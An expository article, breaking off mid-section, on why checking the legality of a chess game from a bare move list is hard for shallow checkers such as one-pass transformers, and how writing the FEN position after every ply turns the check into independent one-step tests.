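# Checking the legality of a long chess game from board positions written after every move

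## Game records, board positions and shallow checkers

A record of a chess game is legal if every move obeys the rules in the position where it was played. A chess program ordinarily checks a record by replaying it. The program sets up the starting position, makes the moves on an internal board, and stops at the first illegal one. Replay is fast but serial, because the program cannot check the sixtieth move until it has made the previous fifty-nine. Some checkers, such as a language model that reads the whole record once and then gives a verdict, cannot carry out more steps in sequence for a longer game. For these checkers, it matters a good deal whether the record contains only the moves or also the position after each one.

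### Moves and how to write them

The international chess federation, FIDE (2022), lists three senses of "move" in the glossary to its *Laws of Chess*, including forty moves by each player in "40 moves in 90 minutes" and one move by one side in "White's best move". Programmers avoid the ambiguity by calling one move by one player a ply, so a game of 40 full moves has 80 plies.

FIDE's notation for scoresheets gives a letter for the piece and the square it reaches. The letters a to h stand for the board's columns, called files, and the numbers 1 to 8 for its rows, called ranks, so Nf3 means that a knight goes to f3. Pawns have no letter, so e4 means that a pawn goes to e4. Chess programs mostly exchange moves in a simpler form, which Meyer-Kahlen (2000) set out in *UCI (=universal chess interface)* as part of a protocol for connecting chess engines to graphical interfaces. A UCI move gives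 the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, as in e2e4. Castling is written as the king's move alone (e1g1), and a pawn promotion adds a letter for the new piece (e7e8q).

A bare move list records a game only in this form, without naming the piece that moves or marking captures and checks. For a benchmark on tracking chess positions, Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, count 20,480 different moves in this format, from 64 departure squares, 64 arrival squares and five promotion values (none, queen, rook, bishop, knight). Most of these are moves that no piece could play. A checker can reject one of them, such as a1b5, without knowing the position, but very few illegal moves in real records can be caught this way.

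### What makes a move legal

FIDE calls a move legal when it meets all the relevant requirements of Articles 3.1 to 3.9 of the Laws of Chess. Many of these describe how the pieces move. Bishops move along diagonals, rooks along files and ranks, and queens along all of these, and none of the three may pass over another piece. A knight jumps to one of the nearest squares that are not on its file, rank or diagonals. The king moves to an adjoining square. A pawn advances one square, or two on its first move, provided the squares are empty, and it captures diagonally forward. No piece may land on a piece of its own colour.

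A player also may not make any move that leaves their own king under attack. Whether a move breaks this rule can depend on pieces far from the one being moved. For example, a knight that is the only piece between its king and an enemy rook on the same file cannot move, even if the rook is at the far end of the board. A checker therefore has to know where every piece stands to apply the rule.

Three special moves complete the list:

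- **Castling** moves the king two squares towards a rook and puts the rook on the square the king has crossed. The player loses the right for good once the king has moved, or with a given rook once that rook has moved. Castling is also unavailable for the moment if a piece stands between king and rook, or if the enemy attacks the king's square, the square it crosses or the square it reaches.
- **En passant** lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares to land beside it, as though that pawn had advanced only one. The right lasts for a single ply.
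- **Promotion** obliges a pawn that reaches the far rank to become a queen, rook, bishop or knight as part of the same move. For a pawn, then, e7e8 without a fifth letter is not a complete move.

The text of a move is not enough to settle any of this, because it does not identify the piece being moved. For example, e1g1 is an ordinary move along the rank if a rook or queen is on e1. If a king is there, it can only be castling, and if a knight is there, it is illegal in every position. Only the earlier moves determine which piece is on e1.

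Even a full picture of the board does not always show whether a move is legal. Suppose a game opens e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1c4 f8c5. White may now castle with e1g1, since the bishop and knight have left the squares between king and rook. If the players first make four more plies, e1e2 g8f6 e2e1 f6g8, every piece is back where it was and White is again to move, but e1g1 is now illegal because the king has moved.

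The legality of an en passant capture also depends on the game's history, but only on the previous ply. In FIDE's sample game for illustrating notation, White's sixth move is e5d6 in UCI form. The pawn moves diagonally onto an empty square, which is legal only because Black's pawn has just jumped from d7 to d5. The capture also removes that pawn from d5, a square that does not appear in the move text.

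Under FIDE's Laws, a position is illegal when no series of legal moves could have reached it. A diagram can therefore look ordinary and still be illegal.

A record can also be wrong because it continues after the game is over. For example, the Laws end a game automatically once each player has made 75 moves without a capture or pawn move, but a later move could still satisfy Articles 3.1 to 3.9. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) leaves draws out of its formal version of the chess problem, which makes the question of legality simpler.

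### A position on one line

What a checker needs from the past fits on one line of text. Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, goes back to a nineteenth-century system by the Scottish journalist David Forsyth. Edwards (1994), in *PGN-Standard*, extended it for use by chess software. A FEN position has six fields with single spaces between them. After White's opening move e2e4 it reads:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1`

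| Field | Here | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | `rnbqkbnr/…/RNBQKBNR` | The board from rank 8 down to rank 1, each rank from file a to file h |
| Side to move | `b` | Black moves next |
| Castling rights | `KQkq` | Both sides keep the right to castle kingside and queenside |
| En passant square | `e3` | The square that a pawn has just jumped over |
| Halfmove clock | `0` | Plies since the last capture or pawn move |
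| Fullmove number | `1` | Starts at 1 and rises after each move by Black |

In the first field, capital letters stand for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The fifth group, `4P3`, describes rank 4, which has four empty squares, a white pawn on e4, and three more empty squares. The seventh, `PPPP1PPP`, describes rank 2, where the `1` marks e2, the square the pawn left.

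The castling field records which castling rights remain, even when castling is not currently possible. White cannot castle in this position because a bishop and a knight are in the way, but the field includes `K` because neither the king nor the rook on h1 has moved. To judge a castling move, a checker reads the remaining rights from the third field and uses the first to determine whether the required squares are empty and unattacked. The two games above differ in the castling field, which is `KQkq` in the first and `kq` in the second.

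The convention for the en passant field is easy to get wrong. Edwards requires the square after every double pawn advance, even if no enemy pawn is in position to capture. That is why `e3` appears here, with the nearest black pawn three ranks away. Walker and Lyons describe their version of the field as recording whether an en passant capture is currently legal, which would make the entry after e2e4 a dash. Either convention gives enough information, but a checker that compares positions character by character has to choose one, or it will reject correct records.

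The fields change over the next two plies in Edwards's example. Black answers with c7c5, and the line now ends `w KQkq c6 0 2`, which means that White is to move, c6 is the new en passant square, the clock is still at zero because Black moved a pawn, and the second full move is about to begin. White then plays g1f3, and the ending becomes `b KQkq - 1 2`, because the en passant right has lapsed and the clock has risen to 1.

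The fields of a FEN position are enough to decide whether the next move is legal and to work out the position that follows. The list of earlier moves isn't needed for this, though it is needed to detect draws by repetition, because a FEN position doesn't record repetitions. The amount of information also stays nearly the same however long the game lasts, since only the two counters grow. Walker and Lyons encode the whole state in 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for everything else.

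In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) make a related point about language models that learn chess from text. Many move lists lead to the same position, and a model given the moves has to rebuild the board internally before it can choose a good reply. A model given the position can skip that work. In their experiments, a model trained on positions picked a strong chess engine's top choice over 60% of the time, against 40% for a model of the same size trained on move lists. This fits the expectation that positions are easier to use, but the two models also differed in their attention mechanism and the source of their training data, which may explain part of the gap. The experiments also tested choosing moves rather than checking them.

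### Depth, size and three classes of problem

Complexity theorists model a computation with few sequential steps as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates without loops that takes bits as input and outputs an answer. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many gates lie on the longest route from any input to the output. Gates that do not depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth corresponds to running time on a machine with unlimited parallel hardware, and size corresponds to the amount of hardware. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a statement about games of every length is about a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and how their size and depth grow with n.

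AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. The simplest example is OR itself, which checks whether any of n bits is 1. A single gate computes it at depth 1 for any n. Checking whether any ply in a game ends on e4 is the same type of problem. A circuit can apply a small test to every ply in parallel and then combine the results with one OR gate.

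TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so, in effect, count in a single step. The standard example is majority, and a chess version is "Did more than half of the plies end on a white square?" AC0 does not contain majority, as Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) point out in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*.

NC1 is the class for circuits of polynomial size whose gates take at most two inputs and whose depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, so doubling the length of the input adds only a fixed number of levels. NC1 contains all of TC0, and the usual example of a problem that seems to need the extra depth is composing a long list of permutations. Suppose five cups hold one ball each, and the balls are swapped between cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The ball that started in cup 5 ends up in cup 3. If the first two swaps are made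 in the opposite order, it ends up in cup 1. Because order matters, counting how often each swap occurs will not give the answer.

A circuit of logarithmic depth can solve the problem by working in pairs. It combines the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time, then combines the results in pairs again until one rearrangement is left. Eighty swaps take seven rounds, and a thousand take ten. Nobody knows how to do it in a fixed number of rounds. Merrill and colleagues cite David Barrington's 1989 theorem that this problem is complete for NC1, which means that if TC0 circuits could solve it, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. The classes are widely conjectured to differ, but there was no proof when Merrill and colleagues wrote in 2024, so "hard for TC0" in what follows means hard unless the conjecture is false.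 They also show that source-target chess moves can encode such permutations, which makes the bare move list hard.

### What one pass of a transformer can compute

The transformer is the neural network behind nearly all large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of numbers, and sends the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The number of layers is the same for a game of 20 plies as for one of 300.

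Merrill and Sabharwal proved that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size can simulate a forward pass, so everything a single pass can decide is in TC0. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have a precision of order log n bits for an input of n tokens, and that the small networks within each layer need little memory. With this precision, a vector can point to any place in the input but cannot hold a compressed copy of the whole input. In rough outline, a function of about log n bits has polynomially many possible inputs, so a shallow circuit can store it as a lookup table. An attention step has to add up n such numbers, which threshold gates can do in constant depth. Each layer therefore adds a constant amount of depth, and since the number of layers is constant, so is the total depth.

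The limit on what a transformer can compute depends on the precision assumed. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) treats precision as one of a transformer's resources and describes log n bits as a common choice. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves a tighter limit for a fixed number of bits: constant-depth transformers then stay within AC0, even if their vectors grow polynomially wide. Real models use a fixed number of bits, so TC0 is a generous estimate of what they can compute.

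The theorem covers a single pass, so it does not apply to text that a model generates step by step. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude this case. A model that writes T tokens runs T passes in sequence, each taking the tokens from earlier passes as input. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers that can do this are strictly more powerful than those that cannot.

The bound is also asymptotic. A fixed network must fail on some inputs once they are long enough, but the bound does not give the length at which failures begin. Finding that length requires experiments. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to compose permutations of five objects in a single pass. A network with two layers kept the running result correct for about 8 permutations, however long the list. Four layers managed about 30, and eight layers about 110. When the networks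 could write the running result after each permutation, they were right at every length tested, up to 128. An eight-layer network can therefore follow a list longer than many chess games, at least for a puzzle with 60 possible states. The theorem does not show that a network will fail at 80 plies in particular.

A trained model can also fall well short of what its depth permits. The same team gave the puzzle in words to open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without reasoning in writing, none scored above 3%, even on lists of four, where guessing would score 1.7%. The largest reached 62% on those lists when it could reason in writing.

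### Shallow graders and certificates

A grader is shallow if the number of steps it performs in sequence stays fixed as the game gets longer. A transformer that reads a game and outputs "legal" or "illegal" as its first token is a shallow grader. He and colleagues prove that any procedure with a constant number of passes is still a shallow circuit, even if later passes use the output of earlier ones. A grader whose written working grows with the length of the game is not shallow, and neither is a program that replays the game.

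A program can check the legality of a chess game quickly and exactly by replaying the moves, so a shallow grader is not needed for that purpose. The case is worth studying because many other tasks have no replay program. Developers use one-pass models for those tasks because a single pass takes far less computation than a long written analysis. Process reward models, which score the steps of a written solution, can work this way, and so does Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026 for jobs such as classification and routing. Chess is convenient for testing what such graders can verify because its rules are unambiguous and a program can compute the right answer for comparison.

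A certificate can help a weak checker. It is extra text that comes with a claim, makes the claim easier to check, and cannot make a false claim pass. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. Testing this from scratch takes some work, but if the claim comes with the note "83 × 97", one multiplication confirms it. Even a note from a liar or a faulty program does no harm, because the checker multiplies the numbers itself. If the number were prime, no note of this kind would pass this check.

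For a shallow circuit, checking a claimed final arrangement of the balls in the cups is as hard as finding it, if the claim includes no working. There are only 120 possible arrangements, so if a shallow circuit could distinguish true claims from false ones, 120 copies of it could run side by side, each on a different arrangement, and the copy that accepted would give the solution. This larger circuit would still be shallow. He and colleagues draw the same conclusion about graders that see only a final result.

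If the claim includes the arrangement after every swap, the checker can start with the initial arrangement and test whether each later one follows from the one before it and the swap between them. Each test involves five cups and one swap. All the tests can run at once, and a single AND gate combines their results, so the checker's depth no longer depends on the length of the list. If the final arrangement is false, at least one test must fail, and the checker rejects the claim. In a chess record, the position after each ply can serve the same purpose as the arrangement after each swap.

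## Why a bare list of moves is hard for a shallow checker

To check a bare move list, a checker must track the position so that it knows which piece makes each move. Merrill and colleagues proved that this tracking is as hard as any problem in NC1. Their proof turns a puzzle about permuting five objects into a chess game, and Barrington's theorem turns every problem in NC1 into that puzzle. An important limitation is that the proof ignores the rules that end a game in a draw.

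### Why logarithmic depth is enough

If we leave out the two move counters, an 8×8 board has fewer than 10^75 possible positions. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, and the side to move, the castling rights and the en passant square multiply the total by a few hundred. A machine that reads a game ply by ply and stores only the current position is therefore a finite automaton, and NC1 circuits can simulate any finite automaton.

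The pairing method that works for the balls and cups also works for a list of moves. Each ply can be treated as a rule that turns every position into another. The rule for e2e4 turns a position in which the move is legal into the position after it. It turns any other position into a special value, "illegal", which no later ply can change. Two neighbouring rules combine into a single rule for both plies, and repeated pairing leaves one rule for the whole game. The game is legal if that rule does not turn the starting position into "illegal".

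The table for one rule would have up to 10^75 rows, so nobody would build this circuit. But the table's size doesn't depend on the length of the game, which is enough to put the check in NC1. This doesn't settle whether a constant-depth circuit could do the check.

### Barrington's theorem

Barrington proved that a list of permutations of five objects can carry out any computation in NC1. *Topology inside NC^1* (Allender, Pochuev and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program as a fixed sequence of instructions. Each instruction specifies one input bit and two permutations, one to apply if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. The answer depends on whether the object that began in first place ends there.

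The main step is to build an AND gate out of permutations. Suppose one block of instructions, A, applies a permutation *a* if a first condition holds and otherwise moves nothing. Another block, B, does the same with a permutation *b* and a second condition. The gate runs A, then B, then A with its effect reversed, then B with its effect reversed. If either condition fails, anything the other block did is undone, so all five objects end up where they started. If both conditions hold, the objects undergo *a*, *b*, *a* undone and *b* undone, which changes their arrangement as long as the order of *a* and *b* matters.

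For example, let *a* send the object in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let *b* send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. The four steps together send 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. This is also a cycle through all five places, so the combined block can serve as an input to the next gate. A NOT gate needs only one extra fixed permutation at the end, and OR follows from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the program about four times as long. An NC1 circuit has logarithmically many levels, so the program's length stays polynomial.

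The chess version needs five pieces because the same construction fails with four. With permutations of four objects, the result after three levels of AND gates is always the permutation that moves nothing. These permutations form a solvable group, and Allender and colleagues note that solvable groups give problems in a class inside TC0.

### How a chess game can shuffle five pieces

Merrill and colleagues put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. The black king is on h1, and White has a king on a1 behind pawns on a2 and b2. Black moves first:

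`rqqqq3/8/8/8/8/8/PP6/K6k b - - 0 1`

Twelve plies then exchange the pieces on a8 and c8.

| Black | White | Effect of Black's ply |
|---|---|---|
| a8a7 | a1b1 | The piece from a8 steps down one square |
| c8c6 | b1a1 | The piece from c8 drops two squares |
| a7c7 | a1b1 | The first piece crosses to the c-file |
| c6a6 | b1a1 | The second piece crosses below it to the a-file |
| c7c8 | a1b1 | The first piece arrives on c8 |
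| a6a8 | b1a1 | The second piece arrives on a8 |

White only moves the king back and forth. Each Black move runs along a file or a rank, so a rook or a queen could make it, and the text is the same for both. Standard notation would name the piece each time, which may make tracking easier. The same pattern can swap the positions of any two of the five pieces, since the squares it needs on the sixth and seventh ranks are empty. None of these moves gives check, because White's pawns block the a-file, the b-file and the long diagonal, and the pieces never reach the one other diagonal that leads to b1.

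Allender and colleagues point out that every instruction in Barrington's program can be reduced to steps that either swap two objects or do nothing. When a step should do nothing, the black king can fill the twelve plies by moving between h1 and g1. Each bit of the original problem then determines which of two fixed blocks of moves to use. A constant-depth circuit can therefore write out the whole game without solving the original problem.

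Merrill and colleagues define the problem so that the first position is part of the input, whereas an ordinary game record begins from the usual starting position. This difference doesn't matter because, as they remark, normal play can reach the constructed position. The record can open with the moves that lead there, which are the same for every puzzle.

### From the position to a verdict

Merrill and colleagues prove that outputting the final board is hard. A legality checker outputs only "legal" or "illegal", and the games described so far are all legal, since every block is legal whichever pieces are on the squares. Their proof alone therefore does not quite show that checking legality is hard.

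After the last block, the record has one more ply, in which Black plays a8b7, a single step along a diagonal. A queen on a8 can make this move, but a rook cannot. No other rule affects the result, because b7 is empty after every complete block and White has no piece that could attack the black king once the queen leaves. The record is therefore legal exactly when the rook is not on a8. A circuit that could check bare move lists would thus solve the permutation puzzle if a NOT gate were added to reverse its output.

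Two short records illustrate this. After the opening moves, the first record swaps a8 with c8, then c8 with e8, then a8 with e8, and ends with a8b7. The rook travels to c8, to e8 and back to a8, so the final ply is illegal. The second record is the same except that it swaps c8 with e8 first. The rook stays on a8 during the first swap, moves to c8 in the second and stays there in the third. A queen ends up on a8, so the final ply is legal. The two records contain the same plies in a different order, so counting how often each move occurs cannot distinguish them.

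### AC0 cannot do it, and TC0 probably cannot

AC0 circuits provably cannot check the legality of a bare list of moves, and the proof needs only two of the five pieces. Any string of bits can be encoded as moves by swapping the pieces on a8 and b8 for each 1 and making waiting moves with the black king for each 0. The rook is back on a8 if the number of 1s is even, so a final a8b7, a diagonal move, is legal exactly when the number is odd. A checker for bare move lists could therefore compute parity, meaning whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, a fact that *Applicative theories can count* (2026) uses to separate two circuit classes. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) traces exponential lower bounds on the size of such circuits to the 1980s.

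This already covers transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, since they stay within AC0. Such a transformer must give the wrong verdict on some bare lists once the lists are long enough, and this does not depend on any unproven conjecture.

TC0 circuits can compute parity easily because they can count, so the argument for them has to use all five pieces. If a TC0 circuit could check bare lists, it could check the games that encode Barrington's programs, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. Conversely, if the classes are the same, some TC0 circuit can check bare lists, because the check is in NC1. With draws left out, bare lists are therefore too hard for TC0 exactly when TC0 and NC1 differ.

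The conditional result also applies to common state-space models, because Merrill and colleagues show that they too stay within TC0. Developers proposed this family of networks, which includes Mamba, as an alternative to the transformer. Their updates are simple enough for a shallow circuit to compute all at once, even though the networks read a text in order and update an internal state as they go, as following a game seems to require.

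### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

In August 2026 it was still unknown whether TC0 and NC1 are different. *TC0 wires*, an entry from that month in an online collection of open problems, shows how small a lower bound on the number of wires, the connections between a circuit's gates, would settle the question. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved in 1997 that a threshold circuit of depth d needs at least n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n bits, where c is about 2.41. At depth five this is roughly n^1.012, barely more than one wire per input bit. Chen and Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the same form would separate TC0 from NC1 if it held for an NC1-complete problem and for every c above 1. By August 2026 nobody had published an improvement on 2.41.

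The small numerical gap may be misleading, because there is a known obstacle to proving a separation. TC0 circuits can compute functions that, as far as anyone knows, no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Many proofs that a circuit class is weak work by finding an easily tested property that most functions have but the class's functions lack. A proof of this kind against TC0 would provide an efficient test that distinguishes its functions from random ones. If no such test exists, a separation needs another kind of proof.

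AI systems then solved a series of famous problems in complexity theory in the autumn. Scott Aaronson's blog post of 25 November, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), covers that week's results, including proofs of VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP), of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, and of the number of linear gates a Fourier transform requires. None of them separates TC0 from NC1. Aaronson now believes a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off, but even that would leave open whether TC0 and NC1 differ, since both lie inside P.

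Two other results are closer in subject. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) improves on work that followed an OpenAI paper, which had broken a four-decade barrier for circuits with three layers of AND and OR gates. Those circuits belong to AC0, where the chess question is already settled. *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, from the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, covers a possible lower bound for circuits of any depth. The researchers Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed an argument in an OpenAI preprint that checking a list for duplicates takes more than linearly many gates. Specialists have yet to verify it. Even if it holds, this problem cannot separate TC0 from anything larger, because a shallow circuit can compare all pairs in the list at once, which puts the problem in AC0.

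*New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) gives the clearest sign that the question was still open. It describes super-polynomial lower bounds for threshold circuits of depth two as a major open problem, and a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would provide such a bound at every constant depth, including two. In March, Chen and colleagues had reached a bound of about n^2.5 gates at depth two, for a function from a class far larger than NC1. No proof separating TC0 from NC1 seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the TC0 half of the argument still rests on a conjecture.

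### Every legal game is finite

Circuit classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, but real chess games have a maximum length. FIDE's Laws end a game under the 75-move rule if it goes too long without a capture or pawn move, or once the same position has appeared five times. The shuffling games contain no captures or pawn moves after the opening, so they can include at most twelve swaps before the game ends.

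The Laws limit the length of every other game too. Each of the 16 pawns can move at most six times, which gives 96 pawn moves, and at most 30 captures are possible. For all the pawns to get past one another, pawns must make at least eight of the captures, so the two totals overlap by eight. That leaves 118 plies that can reset the 75-move count. Each can come 150 plies after the one before, which gives 17,700 plies. Three plies are lost because the player making these moves has to change three times, so the longest possible game has 17,697 plies, or 8,848 full moves and one more by White.

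Under the full Laws, any list of moves longer than the maximum game length is illegal. Only finitely many lists fit within that limit, so in principle a circuit could store the right verdict for each in a table, which puts checking a bare list in AC0. The hardness result therefore needs a slightly different game. Merrill and colleagues leave out draws, so the shuffling of pieces can go on forever.

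Enlarging the board also works. A pawn move resets the count and ensures that no earlier position can return. On a board with n files and n ranks, White has about n pawns with about n moves each, and can play one of these moves in every block in place of a king move. The game can then last for about n² blocks even with the draw rules in force. Because the number of possible positions now grows with the board, the argument that the check is in NC1 no longer applies, but the check is still at least as hard as NC1 by the same argument as before.

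For the standard board, the finite limit is of little practical use because a table of all games of even 80 plies is far too large to build. A real grader needs another method.

### Ordinary games may be easier

The hardness result is also about the worst case. It guarantees that a shallow checker fails on some long lists, but those lists could all come from games that nobody plays, in which Black has four queens and the white king only steps back and forth.

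In ordinary games, a checker can take a shortcut to find out which piece is on e1. It looks for the most recent ply that ended on e1, then for the most recent earlier ply that ended on the square the piece came from, and so on back to the start. Apart from complications such as castling, the number of lookups is the number of moves the piece has made. In an 80-ply game, the 32 pieces make an average of two and a half moves each, though an active queen or king will make many more. Attention is well suited to these lookups, so a few dozen layers might be enough for most pieces in most games. In the shuffling games, however, a piece makes three moves in every swap it takes part in, so its chain of lookups keeps growing.

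If TC0 and NC1 differ, shuffling games are hard on average, not just in rare cases, because any list of permutations can be disguised as a random one. After each permutation, insert a random shuffle, and undo it just before the next. Merge each original permutation with its neighbouring shuffles, and the list looks random but has the same outcome. Random shuffles of the other four objects at the beginning and end hide the rest of the outcome without affecting whether the first object returns to its starting place. Suppose a TC0 circuit gave the right answer on 95% of random lists. Running it on many disguised copies of one list and taking a majority vote would give the right answer for every list, and the combined circuit would still be in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no such circuit can exist for all lengths. Human games avoid this difficulty because they are not random shuffles.

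Trained networks can also fail on problems that their complexity class does not rule out. Merrill and colleagues trained several kinds of network on three puzzles, each with 60 possible states, and looked for the fewest layers needed to get more than 90% of test lists entirely right. On permutations of five objects, a recurrent network, which updates its state one step at a time, needed only one layer at every length they tried. Transformers and the common state-space models needed more layers as the lists grew. The same happened on a second puzzle where order matters, even though TC0 circuits can solve it. Either these networks cannot express the shallow solution, or training does not find it. A proof that TC0 equals NC1 would therefore not be enough to show that one-pass models are reliable on bare move lists, and their accuracy on human and random games has to be measured.

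## How a position after every move splits the check into single moves

A trace of a game with k plies contains the moves m₁ to mₖ and the positions s₀ to sₖ, where s₀ is the position before the first move and each later sᵢ is the position after move mᵢ. A checker needs only the positions just before and after a move to test it, so it can test all the moves at the same time. If s₀ is the true starting position and every test passes, the whole game is legal.

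### The one-step check

Step(s, m, s′) is the test of a move m between two written positions, s and s′. It passes if m is legal in s and s′ agrees in every field with the position that m produces from s.

To test legality, the checker confirms that the piece on the departure square belongs to the side to move and applies the rules for that piece. The position s contains everything it needs. The squares show whether the path is clear and which pieces attack the king, the castling field shows which rights remain, and the en passant field shows whether a pawn may move diagonally onto an empty square. The checker then makes the move and rejects it if it leaves the mover's king under attack.

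The fields of s′ must have these values:

| Field of s′ | Required value |
|---|---|
| Squares | The departure square is empty, and the arrival square holds the piece that moved, or the new piece after a promotion. Castling also moves the rook. An en passant capture also empties the captured pawn's square. All other squares are as in s. |
| Side to move | The other side from s |
| Castling rights | The rights in s, except that a right ends if m leaves or reaches the starting square of its king or its rook |
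| En passant square | The square a pawn has just jumped over, or a dash after any other move |
| Halfmove clock | 0 after a capture or pawn move, otherwise one more than in s |
| Fullmove number | One more than in s after a move by Black, otherwise the same |

The castling rule includes moves that reach a square because a rook can be captured as well as moved. If Black captures the rook on h1, White permanently loses the right to castle kingside, even if the other rook later moves to h1. In an en passant capture, the captured pawn is on the capturing pawn's destination file and starting rank, so e5d6 removes the pawn on d5.

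Step needs no separate rule for checkmate or stalemate, because neither leaves a legal move. Step ignores draws, as does the formal problem that Merrill and colleagues proved hard. Step could enforce the 75-move rule by rejecting any move from a position whose clock has reached 150, but it can't detect repetition, which depends on earlier positions that neither s nor s′ records.

### Five plies of the Ruy Lopez

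The opening called the Ruy Lopez begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. As a trace, it has five plies and six positions:

| | Move | Position after it |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1` |
| s₁ | e2e4 | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1` |
| s₂ | e7e5 | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq e6 0 2` |
| s₃ | g1f3 | `rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2` |
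| s₄ | b8c6 | `r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3` |
| s₅ | f1b5 | `r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3` |

The last check uses only s₄, f1b5 and s₅. In s₄, it is White's turn and a white bishop is on f1. The move is legal because e2, d3, c4 and b5 are empty and no black piece attacks the king on e1 afterwards. In s₅, f1 is empty, the bishop is on b5, and the other 62 squares are unchanged. Black is to move, all four castling rights remain, and the en passant field is a dash. The clock has gone from 2 to 3 because the bishop captured nothing, and the fullmove number is still 3 because White made the move.

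The square e2 is already empty in s₄, so the check does not use e2e4, the move that opened the bishop's diagonal.

If s₃ wrongly puts the white knight on h3, the third check fails, because g1f3 cannot produce that position. If s₄ and s₅ repeat the mistake, the fourth and fifth checks still pass, because b8c6 and f1b5 are also legal with the knight on h3. If s₄ instead has the knight back on f3, the fourth check fails too. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how many positions are wrong, but the earliest failure always marks the first illegal move or the first wrong position.

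### Two ways to write the en passant square

The convention for the en passant field matters when a program compares positions as text. The table above follows Edwards's rule for FEN, so the field has an entry after both double pawn advances. Walker and Lyons, who count only captures that are currently legal, would write dashes instead. If the trace follows one convention and the checker the other, two of the five checks wrongly report an error.

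Some chess software follows a third convention and writes the square whenever an enemy pawn stands beside the pawn that has advanced. This usually gives the same result as asking whether the capture is legal, but not always. Take this position, with Black to move:

`4k3/2p5/8/KP5r/8/8/8/8 b - - 0 1`

Black plays c7c5, and the pawn lands next to the white pawn on b5. If White captured en passant, both pawns would leave the fifth rank and Black's rook on h5 would attack White's king on a5, so the capture is illegal. Edwards's rule and the rule about neighbouring pawns both give `c6`, while the rule about legal captures gives a dash.

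All three conventions allow the same next moves, because a checker tests any en passant capture for legality anyway. A safe checker can therefore work out each acceptable entry from s and m, and accept any of them. It then establishes that the written positions are correct except for this difference in notation.

The checker should not skip the en passant field altogether. Suppose a game goes e2e4 a7a6 e4e5 d7d5 g1f3 a6a5. White could have captured with e5d6 immediately after d7d5, but not two plies later. If the last written position still has `d6` in its en passant field and the checker does not compare that field, it will accept the late capture as legal.

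Other differences in notation can cause false alarms. A faulty program might write two neighbouring empty squares as `11` instead of `2`. Reading each line into squares and fields and comparing those is safer than comparing the text.

### Why the small checks are enough

Suppose s₀ is the true starting position. Then all the one-step checks pass if and only if every move is legal and every written position is the true one.

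One direction is immediate. If the moves are legal and the positions are true, each check passes by definition.

The other direction follows by induction. The position s₀ is true by assumption. Suppose sᵢ₋₁ is the true position after i − 1 plies and Step(sᵢ₋₁, mᵢ, sᵢ) passes. Then mᵢ is legal in sᵢ₋₁, the position the player actually faced. A legal move leads to only one position, and sᵢ agrees with it in every field, so sᵢ is also true. The same reasoning applies to each later ply.

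A FEN position and a move together determine whether the move is legal and what the next position is, so the argument holds no matter who wrote the positions or why. If a game is illegal, no written positions can pass every check, so a trace meets the definition of a certificate. A legal game has only one valid trace, apart from differences in notation.

A failed trace does not prove that the game is illegal, because the writer may have made a mistake in recording a legal game, such as putting a knight on the wrong square. To prove that a game is illegal, someone can supply a valid trace that ends just before the illegal move. The checker confirms the trace and then tests the game's next move from the trace's last position. If that move fails, the game is illegal.

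### If the first position is not fixed

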